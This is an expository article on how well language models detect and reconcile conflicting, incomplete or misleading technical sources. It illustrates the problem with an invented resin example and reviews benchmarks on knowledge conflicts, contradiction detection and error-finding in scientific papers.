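# Can language models reconcile contradictory and deliberately obscured technical sources?

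## What reconciling technical sources involves

Reconciling technical sources means answering a factual question from several documents that disagree, leave something out or mislead. Engineers do it when a handbook and a supplier's sheet list different values for the same material, and physicians do it when two trials of the same drug have opposite results. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies to requests, now do a good deal of this reading for people. They read fast, but it is much less clear how well they notice that two documents disagree, work out why, and answer with no more confidence than the evidence allows.

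Sources often disagree even on plain questions. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a research survey, cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google returned conflicting evidence. Technical questions pose further problems because a figure usually holds only under certain conditions, and authors sometimes withhold part of the answer for commercial or security reasons.

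### One resin and six documents

An invented case helps to separate the difficulties. A factory wants to know at what temperature an industrial resin, a liquid that hardens when heated, reaches full strength. Neither the resin nor the documents about it exist. A search turns up six of them:

| Document | Temperature | What else the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's data sheet | 120 °C | The figure applies to the maker's standard layer |
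| Journal paper | 95 °C | The researchers used a thinner layer |
| Patent | 60 to 200 °C | Nothing about which temperature works best |
| Trade summary | 150 °C | No source for the figure |
| Two websites | 150 °C | Both copy the trade summary |

The 120 and the 95 can both be right. The maker and the researchers may have measured layers of different thickness, and a thin layer warms through more easily than a thick one. This is an apparent conflict, in which findings look opposed but different conditions explain them.

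The patent is accurate but nearly useless to the reader because it claims a wide range without identifying the best point inside it. The applicant has little reason to advertise that point, since the claim keeps competitors out of the whole range. This is a case of omission, whether or not anyone intended it.

The 150 °C figure is harder to explain. It could be an honest error if somebody misread 120 or took the number from another product's sheet. It could also be misdirection, meaning false or slanted content written to lead readers to a wrong conclusion. For example, a rival might want the resin to look expensive to process. The number would be the same either way, but misdirection would cast doubt on everything else by that author, while an honest error would affect only this figure.

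Three of the six documents give the 150 °C figure, but all three rely on the same unsourced line, so a reader who counted documents would choose the worst-supported number in the table. Averaging is no better, because the mean of the five single figures is 133 °C, a temperature that nobody reported. A careful reader would answer that layers of the maker's thickness need 120 °C, that thinner ones may need only about 95 °C according to one paper, and that the 150 °C figure deserves no weight until someone finds its source.

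Getting to that answer takes several steps, roughly in this order:

1. Find the passages that bear on the question and notice where they disagree.
2. Check whether the figures can be compared at all: the same resin, thickness and heating time, and the same meaning of "full strength".
3. Look for what each source leaves out.
4. Consider whether anyone wrote any of it to mislead.
5. Trace repeated claims to their origin, and weigh the sources that remain.
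6. Decide which answer the evidence best supports, a step known as adjudication, and state it with fitting confidence. If the evidence does not settle the question, decline to answer, which is abstention.

The order matters. Someone who skips the second step will try to choose between 95 and 120 when there is no choice to make.

### How documents reach a model

In the simplest arrangement, a user chooses the documents and pastes them into the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component chooses documents that match the question and adds them to the prompt. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training research agents, describes how these agents split a complex request into smaller goals, run their own web searches, examine the sources and write an answer with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, describes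 the process as a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, which continues until the agent can write its report with enough confidence.

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that can search for a list of titles, addresses and short extracts, fetch the text of one page, or stop. They ask that its final report be based on the documents, stay consistent across them and cover the whole task. One error they describe is "contradiction neglect", in which an agent does not cross-check conflicting sources and relies on those it found early or that stood out. An agent that opened the trade summary first would be at risk of this error.

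The route also changes what a conflict looks like. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got extracts with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of the company's first car. An extract from the resin paper could likewise show "95 °C" but cut off the sentence about thickness, leaving the agent with an apparent contradiction that it could resolve only by opening the page.

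### Conflict with a document and conflict with training

A model also draws on parametric knowledge, which it learned in training rather than from the documents it is given. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls a clash between this knowledge and the documents a "context-memory conflict", and a clash among the documents an "inter-context conflict". It also describes conflicts within the model's own memory, which show up when the model answers the same question differently after a change of wording.

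The right way to resolve a conflict depends on its cause. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflict, in which a document contradicts what the model learned in training, to two main causes. If the world has changed since training, the model should follow the document. If the document contains false text, the model should often rely on what it learned instead. A rule such as "always follow the document" therefore helps in the first case and hurts in the second. When two documents disagree with each other, no such default is available.

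If the resin were real, a model might have been trained on the trade summary and its copies, and 150 °C would be part of its parametric knowledge before it received the data sheet. Invented cases like this one are useful because a model has no prior knowledge of them, so the whole disagreement lies among the documents.

### How researchers came to sort conflicts

Early work tested only whether a claim was true. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, altering many by negating them, swapping a name or making them more specific. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and marked the sentences that justified either of the first two labels. If a page described Shakira only as a Colombian singer, the claim that she is Canadian would be labelled "not enough info", since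 a person can hold both citizenships.

The best baseline system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to supply the right evidence. It therefore reached the right verdict without the right sentences for about a fifth of the claims. FEVER left out disagreement between sources. All its evidence came from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, which the annotators took as reliable, and it had no label for a claim that one page supports and another refutes.

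Work on knowledge conflicts began with conflicts between a text and the model's memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They computed a memorization ratio, *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the model still gave the original answer and *p*ₛ the share in which it gave the substitute. A model trained on a general question set rarely gave the substitute in more than half of cases and reverted to the original in up to 20%. One trained on news questions reverted in up to 75%. Larger models had higher memorization ratios. Each test used a single passage, so the study did not cover conflicts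 between documents.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, supplied up to 100 passages, which is closer to what a search returns. With that many passages, and with the substitute in every one that had contained the answer, the ratio fell to 3.6% on one question set and 8.5% on another. When they changed the answer in only some of the passages, the models tended to give whichever answer matched their training, and their confidence scores barely moved. The models in both studies were small by current standards, and the percentages are of historical interest only. Both teams also built their conflicts artificially, mostly by swapping names, so the conflicts lacked the history behind real disagreements, such as a different thickness or an unsourced summary.

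*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) introduced real claims, collecting 4,568 from the work of 50 fact-checking organizations. It added a fourth label to FEVER's set, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Combining these is a weakness for technical work. "The resin hardens between 60 and 200 °C" and "the resin reaches full strength at 95 °C" would get the same label, although the first needs a missing fact and the second a missing condition.

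Cattan and colleagues sorted conflicts by type and described the kind of answer a sensible person would give for each. They gathered 458 questions, with an average of about nine web pages per question. Two annotators read the pages for each question, and a third reviewed their decision.

| Type | Example question | Expected answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | One clear answer, without hedging | 161 |
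| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | The partial answers combined, with no pretence of a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the disagreement | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | The most recent figure | 62 |
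| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | The correct answer, ignoring the false source | 5 |

When Cattan and colleagues told models the correct type of conflict between sources, the answers took the expected form 24 percentage points more often on average than with a plain prompt. When the models had to identify the type themselves, the highest score was 65.3%, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025.

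The scheme has gaps when applied to technical sources. It includes only five cases of misinformation, too few to measure resistance to false documents well. Cattan and colleagues suppose there are so few because search engines rank such pages low. They also dropped 18 questions for which the search found nothing relevant, so they didn't test whether models abstain when the sources lack an answer. None of the scheme's types covers a document that leaves out what the reader needs. The questions are also everyday web questions, which seldom depend on technical details such as a layer's thickness.

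*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the sorting to six types across 5,781 samples, but again has no type for omission. One of the added types, granularity, covers answers that are compatible but differ in precision, as the patent's range and the data sheet's figure do. The paper also separates explicit conflicts, which are visible from a direct comparison, from implicit ones, which take at least two steps of inference to find. On questions where the conflict lay in the reasoning, the best of the seven models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 44.3% of the time.

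After sorting conflicts, an evaluator still has to decide how to score an answer that contains one. Many automatic checks break an answer into single claims and count a claim as supported if any document supports it. In the resin case, 95, 120 and 150 °C would all pass. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares every claim with every document and labels each pair as support, contradiction or irrelevant. One of its two measures is the share of claims that have both support and contradiction. The other divides the number of documents that contradict a claim by the number that either support or contradict it, then averages this across claims; lower is better.

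This exposes the disagreement, as intended, but does not identify the right figure. If the patent is excluded as irrelevant and every different number counts as a contradiction, the claim of 150 °C has three documents for it and two against, so the ratio of opposing to total documents is 0.4. The claim of 120 °C has one for it and four against, a ratio of 0.8. The copied figure of 150 °C therefore scores better than the maker's own 120 °C, because the measure counts copies as independent sources.

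### Four states of the evidence

The most useful scheme for technical questions comes from *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical research questions that defines four evidence states. With two small additions, the resin case illustrates all four.

| State | Definition | Resin example | Fitting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The findings agree or complement one another | The data sheet (120 °C) and the patent (60 to 200 °C) | 120 °C, which lies within the patent's range |
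| Apparent conflict | The findings look opposed, but different conditions explain them | The data sheet (120 °C) and the paper on a thinner layer (95 °C) | The figure for the reader's own thickness |
| Substantive conflict | The findings oppose each other, and the available documents do not reconcile them | A second laboratory repeats the maker's test on the same thickness and reports 135 °C | The better-supported figure, with the other as a limitation |
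| Insufficient evidence | The documents do not establish the answer | Only the patent, and a paper on the temperature at which the hardened resin softens | Abstention, with a note of what is missing |

Researchers disagree about how to answer when sources substantively conflict. Cattan and colleagues expect a neutral summary when studies disagree, while Zhang and colleagues expect one main conclusion. A neutral summary may be the only honest answer for someone writing a handbook, but it doesn't tell someone who has to set an oven which setting to use.

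A state describes a question and a particular set of documents, so it can change when the documents change. If the journal paper had not mentioned its thinner layer, the same two numbers would be in substantive conflict, because nothing in the documents would explain the difference. A difference in method makes a conflict merely apparent only if the reported conditions account for the gap.

Classifying sources by the four states also means taking each document at face value. The trade summary's 150 °C and the data sheet's 120 °C look like a substantive conflict, but there may be no measurement behind the 150 °C figure. A reader has to find out where that figure came from before the label is meaningful.

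## Finding contradictions in long papers and large collections

Before anyone can trace the 150 °C value to its origin, they have to notice that it conflicts with another value. In the resin case, the values are next to each other in a short table. In a real search, one may be in a footnote and another in a figure caption several hundred pages away, and a model that reads both may never connect them.

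### Extracting and pairing claims

A systematic search for contradictions has four steps:

1. Extract the claims. The model rewrites each factual statement so that it makes sense alone, with its conditions attached: "the resin reaches full strength at 95 °C in the thinner layer", not "95 °C was enough".
2. Pair the claims that concern the same subject, here the resin's hardening temperature.
3. Test each pair by asking whether both claims can be true.
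4. Keep the original passages for every flagged pair, so that a person can check whether the rewritten claims are faithful to them.

The second step is meant to save work. Twenty documents make 190 pairs, and Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, considered comparing even that many impractical for a search assistant that has to reply quickly. If each document contains 50 claims, there are 1,000 claims and 499,500 pairs of claims. Since *n* claims make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, doubling a collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

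Comparing only some pairs can miss contradictions. If the journal paper calls the resin by its chemical name and the data sheet uses the trade name, a filter that matches words will not pair the two claims. Other contradictions appear only when three documents are read together. Suppose one report states that a laboratory hardened the resin at 120 °C, and another states that it used its small oven. These two claims are compatible with each other, but the oven's manual gives a maximum of 100 °C. Comparing documents in pairs will not find this contradiction, and 20 documents make 1,140 sets of three to check.

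The alternative is to put all the documents into one prompt and ask whether anything in them conflicts. Gokul and colleagues tried this on 1,867 sets of documents, about five-eighths of which contained a contradiction that a model had written for the test. With a plain prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was right 90% of the time when it reported a contradiction (its precision), but it found only 30% of the real contradictions (its recall).

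The test itself may be part of the difficulty. Two human annotators read 40 of the three-document cases and found a conflict in only 17. Either people also find such contradictions hard to spot, or the model that wrote the cases often failed to include one.

### Why most flags can be false

Real contradictions are rare among pairs of claims, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 pairs contradict each other, a detector with 80% recall finds 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 pairs, it produces 49 false alarms. Only 16 of its 65 flags, or about one in four, are correct.

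Precision therefore depends on three quantities: the share of pairs that really conflict (*p*), the recall (*r*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*).

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If only 2 of the 1,000 pairs conflicted, the same detector would flag about 50 harmless pairs and one or two real contradictions. The pairing step can also reduce false alarms. Suppose it discards 800 of the 1,000 pairs but keeps 18 of the 20 real contradictions in the original example. The detector then flags about 14 real contradictions and 9 harmless pairs, so about three in five flags are right. But it finds only 14 of the 20 contradictions, instead of 16 without the filtering.

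A stricter detector usually catches more contradictions but raises more false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot legal citations that do not support the sentence they are attached to. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. When the case was right but the page was wrong, recall fell to 36.5–60.6% on court opinions, because the models often accepted a page on the same topic as support. A prompt that required closer comparison with the page raised both recall and the false-alarm rate. No model combined high recall with few false alarms on the hard examples.

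Even a correct flag only marks two statements that look incompatible. Someone who compares their conditions may find that they don't conflict.

### Conflicts across documents

Tests of whether models can detect contradictions usually tell them to look for them, but people who ask an assistant a question seldom do. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) placed three incompatible statements in 5,000 words of Wikipedia text and, without warning the model, asked a question such as "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?" The text gave the fictional country's capital as Dralveth in one place, Fyrundell in another and Zequarith in a third. No answer was correct, so a good reply would have pointed out the disagreement.

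Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, 82.6% of replies gave only one of the three names. Another 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. The share of replies with only one name ranged from 64.6% for Qwen2.5 32B to 98.2% for Gemma 2 9B. In a later talk, Kurfalı (2026) called this "conflict blindness" and distinguished it from hallucination because the text supports the model's answer, but the model ignores equally good support for another.

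The average overstates the problem for the strongest models of the time. In a pilot with 50 texts, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose, but Kurfalı and Östling left them out of the main test to save money. Their prompt also ended with "Answer:", which encourages models to give a single name.

When a model did choose, repetition had a strong effect. Stating a name five times instead of once multiplied the odds that a model would favour it by 2.3 to 63, depending on the model. This bias would favour the copied 150 °C. The evidence on recency, a preference for whatever comes last, is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Some models favoured later statements and others earlier ones, and the arrangement of the text could reverse the preference. Llama 3.1 8B's odds of picking the third statement were about an eighth of its odds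 of picking the first when the three statements came in a row at the start of the text, but about 14 times as high when they were spread out near the end.

Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, built ConfRAG from real web pages, which are messier than planted sentences. It has 1,814 questions, with an average of 9.58 pages for each. The pages explicitly contradicted one another for 57.2% of the questions. This is much higher than the 25% that Liu and Roth cite for ordinary Google queries, but Yuan and colleagues deliberately selected questions likely to divide opinion.

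One question asks whether people with a cold should avoid dairy. One page says yes, because a milk protein can increase mucus, and two say no, because milk soothes the throat. ConfRAG sets three tasks on such material:

- **Answer clustering:** group the pages that give the same answer. A score of 1 means that the groups match those of the human annotators, and 0 means no meaningful agreement.
- **Answer coverage:** state every distinct answer found in the pages.
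- **Reason coverage:** give the reasons behind each answer. A reason earns credit only if the model also found the answer it belongs to.

| | Answer clustering | Answer coverage | Reason coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers (150 questions) | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.133 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.370 | 0.452 | 0.151 |
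| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.105 |

The answers were probably better than their coverage scores, because the scoring program searched for fixed keywords and could reject a correct answer that used other words. Even the volunteers reached only 0.510. The gap between people and models is more informative than either score, and it is widest for clustering.

The test was also easier than real use because Yuan and colleagues gave each model five of the pages and told it how many groups of answers to find, so no model had to discover that a disagreement existed. GPT-4.1 grouped pages better when they openly contradicted one another (0.51) than when they did not (0.40), perhaps because clear opposition is easier to sort than slight differences. Its answer coverage fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four.

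### Errors planted in one paper

A single long paper can contradict itself, as when the abstract reports a larger gain than the results table. To test whether models can find such errors, some researchers insert errors into sound papers, so they know exactly what a model should find. Others collect papers with known errors, which is more realistic, but the papers may also contain errors no one has identified.

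Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built the *FLAWS* benchmark by making 713 altered copies from 623 papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They had a model list a paper's main claims and rewrite passages to undermine one of them. They then discarded errors that looked too easy, including any that a fresh copy of the same model could find. Only 5% of the 9,154 errors that GPT-5 wrote passed this filter. *FLAWS* therefore measures performance on errors that at least one strong model had already missed, and its scores are weak evidence of how well models find ordinary mistakes.

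Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, comes closest to the subject of contradiction. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions, each of which conflicted with something else in the paper, such as a table or a figure. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed the papers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was easy and the models quickly reached the top of the scale, so Litvak made later versions harder, partly by deleting text.

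In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They also ran every reviewer on clean copies of the papers so they could count false alarms.

| Test | Planted errors | Model | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 | GPT-5 | 39.1% within ten passages | Not measured |
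| Alharbi | 145 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Pixtral Large | 12.1%, or 22.2% with an instruction to verify | Not measured |
| Litvak | 100 | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 (astrophysics) | GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | Below 10% for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 (machine learning) | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | Below 10% for most systems |

The rows do not form a ranking, because each team decided how hard to make its errors. The missing false-alarm figures also matter. In FLAWS, where each paper had one planted error, GPT-5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper and ranked the error first only 9.0% of the time. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227. Some of the extra comments may point to real flaws in the original papers, but nobody checked them. Zubeldia and colleagues did check such comments in their own test,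 though they counted only definite objections, not comments open to interpretation.

Instructions made a large difference for some models. In Alharbi's test, a one-sentence instruction to cross-check claims nearly doubled detection. Without it, neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as text saying that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test on astrophysics papers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 11.9% to 37.3% when detailed instructions replaced a one-line request for a referee report, while GPT-5.5 barely changed, from 60.5% to 61.3%.

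In astrophysics, the hardest errors to catch were those that required a second document. Zubeldia and colleagues altered some sentences so that they misreported a cited paper, and GPT-5.5 caught about a fifth of these errors. Their system, Skepthical, caught 46.7% by fetching the cited papers and comparing them with the text. In machine learning, several models that were not required to do this did as well as Skepthical or slightly better, apparently because their training had already covered the literature. Training would not have covered an obscure data sheet, so it is safer to assume that a model must open the document.

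In Litvak's test, combining different models helped, but rerunning the same model caught no additional errors. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions.

### Errors that authors really made

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 papers. Each paper's authors had acknowledged its errors, and 32 of the errors led to a retraction. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) uses 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, and lets each model report up to five problems per paper.

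Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) audited 2,500 published AI papers in *To Err Is Human*. One GPT-5 call listed possible mistakes and another removed those it judged to be false, which left an average of 4.7 per paper. Human experts checked all 316 flagged mistakes in 60 of the papers. Because the total number of errors in a published paper is unknown, the team measured recall separately, using 90 planted errors.

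| Test | Material | Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 acknowledged errors | o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | 245 withdrawn papers | o3 | 48.2% | 29.5% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | 245 withdrawn papers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60 published papers | GPT-5 | 60.0% (planted errors) | 83.2% |

The precision figures range from 6.1% to 83.2% largely because the teams defined a false alarm differently. SPOT counts every report that is not on its list as false. Since 76 of its 83 papers have one listed error, a model that reports five problems in such a paper cannot score above 20%. Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that models were finding real errors missing from the list. The audit by Bianchi and colleagues makes that harder to believe, at least for AI papers, where experts confirmed 263 of the 316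 flags. Most of those were minor, and the experts rated only 86 as substantive. The 60 audited papers were also not typical, because each had at least one flag that GPT-5 had marked as potentially substantive.

Measured recall also depends on the grader. Zhang and Abernethy counted a hit only when two models agreed that a report matched the authors' stated reason for withdrawal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, o3's recall would have been 80.4% instead of 48.2%.

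The kind of error matters even more. Given four attempts at SPOT, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and almost none of the mathematical errors. An overall score doesn't show these differences, and someone checking the resin paper would want to know whether a model can read its graphs.

Newer models do better on the mathematical part. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 29 of SPOT's errors in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass. Google's tool, built on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into overlapping segments, gives the harder ones more computing time, and has a separate reviewer check each segment with access to the whole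 paper. A final step merges the reports and uses web searches to remove invented references.

Neither score is comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covers every type of error and comes from a stricter grader. The papers also date from 2024 or later, so a 2026 model's training data may include them or their corrections. Jayaram and colleagues did not count false alarms on SPOT. In a trial of an earlier version at a theoretical computer science conference, 55.8% of authors who answered a survey said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

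The most recent model in any of these tests is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test on 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, that uses corrections in later versions as evidence of real defects. The test measures only recall and does not penalize extra reports, so it favours models that report more problems. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, against 2 to 7 for the others, so checking its work on all 200 preprints would mean reviewing about 3,000 reported problems.

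## Deciding whether two findings can be compared

When a model flags two findings that seem to disagree, the reader has to check whether they describe the same thing, measured in the same way and under the same conditions, before deciding which source to trust. In the resin case, the maker's 120 °C and the journal paper's 95 °C may apply to layers of different thickness.

Many disagreements in biology may disappear when only findings from the same context are compared. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2015), in *Context-based resolution of semantic conflicts in biological pathways*, used software to extract statements such as "A increases B" from a curated database and about 13 million abstracts. Almost 20% of the interactions had reports of opposite effects. When the team compared only statements about the same organ, cell type, disease and drug, up to 86% of these conflicts disappeared. For example,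 the proteins TAK1 and TAB1 together switch on a signalling pathway in connective-tissue cells from mouse embryos, but in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, TAK1 stops TAB1 from switching it on.

The 86% is probably too high. Smaller groups of statements are less likely to contain both directions, whether or not the organ or cell type caused the disagreement. The software also attached each context term to every statement in the same abstract, so some conflicts may have disappeared because statements were given the wrong context.

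### Which details to line up

| Detail | What to check | How it could mislead in the resin case |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Is it the same substance and grade? | Two grades share a trade name |
| Dose | Did both studies use the same amount? | One layer is thicker |
| Time | Did both wait equally long? | One laboratory heats for an hour, another overnight |
| Measurement | Do both numbers measure the same property? | "Full strength" means resistance to pulling in one test and to bending in another |
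| Population | Did both study the same kind of subject or sample? | One team tests laboratory strips, another factory parts |
| Direction of cause | Does the study ask the same question? | A study of how heat affects strength cannot show whether stronger grades need more heat |

*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 details of this kind for biomedical papers, including geography and the strain of an organism. Its example pairs two claims about the antibiotic colistin: that a cut-off of 2 mg/L correctly identifies treatable bacteria in Greek intensive care units, and that the same cut-off misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in a Thai survey. Differences in geography, bacterial strains and laboratory tests explain the gap.

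Differences in what was measured are easy to miss when the numbers share a unit. *MediSyn*, a paper on a tool that displays drug data from several databases, describes a case in which one database used the concentration that halves a target's activity (IC50) and another used a measure of how tightly the drug binds (Kd). A participant in the user study suggested that such differences might explain why the databases disagreed about drug effects. A reversal of cause and effect is just as easy to miss. One question in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues asks how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts supplied with it examine how prolactin affects sodium.

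The details needed to compare two findings are often missing. *Titles and abstracts of scientific reports ignore variation among species* (Migeon, 2014) checked more than 1,000 biology articles and found that many did not name the species in the title or abstract. A research agent that read only abstracts could compare a mouse result with a human one without knowing it. Even when papers give full details, the studies may have too little in common to compare. *Analgesia for Sheep in Commercial Production*, a review of pain relief, found that studies of the same drug in the same species differed in the animals' age, the dose, the route, the painful procedure and the measure of pain. A model would be right to report these differences instead of choosing between the studies.

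A reader can also make the opposite mistake and explain a contradiction away by pointing to a difference that doesn't matter, since no two studies are identical. The resin's maker and the researchers may work in different countries, but that would hardly account for a gap of 25 °C, whereas geography can matter a great deal for bacteria. Judging which differences matter takes knowledge of the subject, so a model has to draw on what it learned in training even when its task is to report what the documents show.

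Hossain and colleagues tested whether models could name the detail that best explained why two claims differed. A model trained for the task was right 56.1% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common detail (55.2%). When the researchers gave it all the relevant details, its accuracy rose to 69.0%. The models were small, and a language model rather than experts wrote the reference answers, so these results are weak evidence about stronger systems.

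### A contradiction among three laboratories

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) presents a puzzle designed to separate the skill of working out which findings are comparable from the skill of reasoning about them afterwards.

In the simplest case, laboratories A, B and C repeat some of one another's experiments under the same conditions, so the true effect in a shared experiment is the same for both laboratories. A copying accident may have reversed all the results in one or more laboratories' records, turning increases into decreases. A and B report the same direction in their shared experiment, so either both sets of records are reversed or neither is. The same goes for B and C. But A and C report opposite directions, so exactly one of them has reversed records.

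Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 0 for intact records and 1 for reversed ones. The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ. The three comparisons then become:

- *a* ⊕ *b* = 0
- *b* ⊕ *c* = 0
- *a* ⊕ *c* = 1

No assignment satisfies all three constraints. If *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, then *a* equals *c*, which contradicts the last line. A solver can only satisfy as many constraints as possible. The eight assignments form four pairs because reversing all three laboratories at once leaves every comparison unchanged.

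| Laboratories with reversed records | A and B match | B and C match | A and C differ | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or all three | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Only C, or A and B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Only A, or B and C | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Only B, or A and C | No | No | No | 0 |

Six of the eight assignments satisfy two constraints, and the other two satisfy none. Each letter appears twice on the left-hand sides, so the XOR of those sides is always 0. The XOR of the right-hand sides is 1, so an odd number of constraints must fail.

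The three-way tie leaves the puzzle without a best answer, so it cannot show whether a model prefers the record or its own expectations.

### Twelve laboratories and a tempting rival

For the real test, Zeevi and colleagues used 12 laboratories and 24 constraints in each case. Shared experiments supplied 22 of the constraints, and the other two came from laboratories whose records were known to be intact or reversed. The team scored all 4,096 assignments for each case and confirmed that exactly one satisfied 23 constraints, one satisfied 22, and no other satisfied more than 21.

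They then turned the 22 experiments into 44 short reports, one from each laboratory in each experiment, with varied wording and no indication of which reports belonged together. Each experiment had an expected direction, such as a treatment raising a gene's activity. In one version of the reports, 15 to 21 more reports matched the expected direction under the rival assignment than under the best-supported one.

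To remove that bias, the team reversed the results in both reports of selected experiments, for example by changing two reported falls to two rises. This changed the biological meaning, but the reports still agreed, so the constraint stayed the same.

Each model was tested on 48 cases under five conditions, with one attempt at each. An answer counted as correct only if it gave all 12 laboratories the right label.

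| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol: best-supported | GPT-5.6 Sol: rival | Claude Opus 5: best-supported | Claude Opus 5: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 6% | 96% | 2% |
| Reports that favour the expected biology | 65% | 31% | 27% | 71% |
| Reports with that bias removed | 77% | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Biased reports and a request to formalize | 88% | 10% | 44% | 56% |
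| The same, plus a sentence on the paired design | 85% | 8% | 92% | 8% |

Both models could usually solve the puzzle when they received the constraints directly, so faulty logic was not the main reason Claude Opus 5 scored only 27% on the biased reports. It chose the rival in 71% of those cases, but in only 2% without the bias. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by 12.5 percentage points without the bias, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

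The added sentence told the model that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. It did not identify the pairs or reveal the answer, yet Claude Opus 5's score rose from 44% to 92%. Without the sentence, Claude may have judged each laboratory by how normal its results looked instead of comparing laboratories with each other. The team saw only final answers and could not check this. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well without the sentence, which suggests that a general request to formalize was enough for it to find the pairs.

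Four other models took the same test. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 92% of the directly stated puzzles but none of those with biased reports, choosing the rival in 88% of the biased ones. Removing the bias raised its score to 69%. The same change raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 31% to 79%. The effect was smaller on average in OpenAI's models, but GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 27% to 60%. Terra and GPT-5.5 solved only 73% of the directly stated puzzles, so some of their mistakes on the reports were probably errors in logic.

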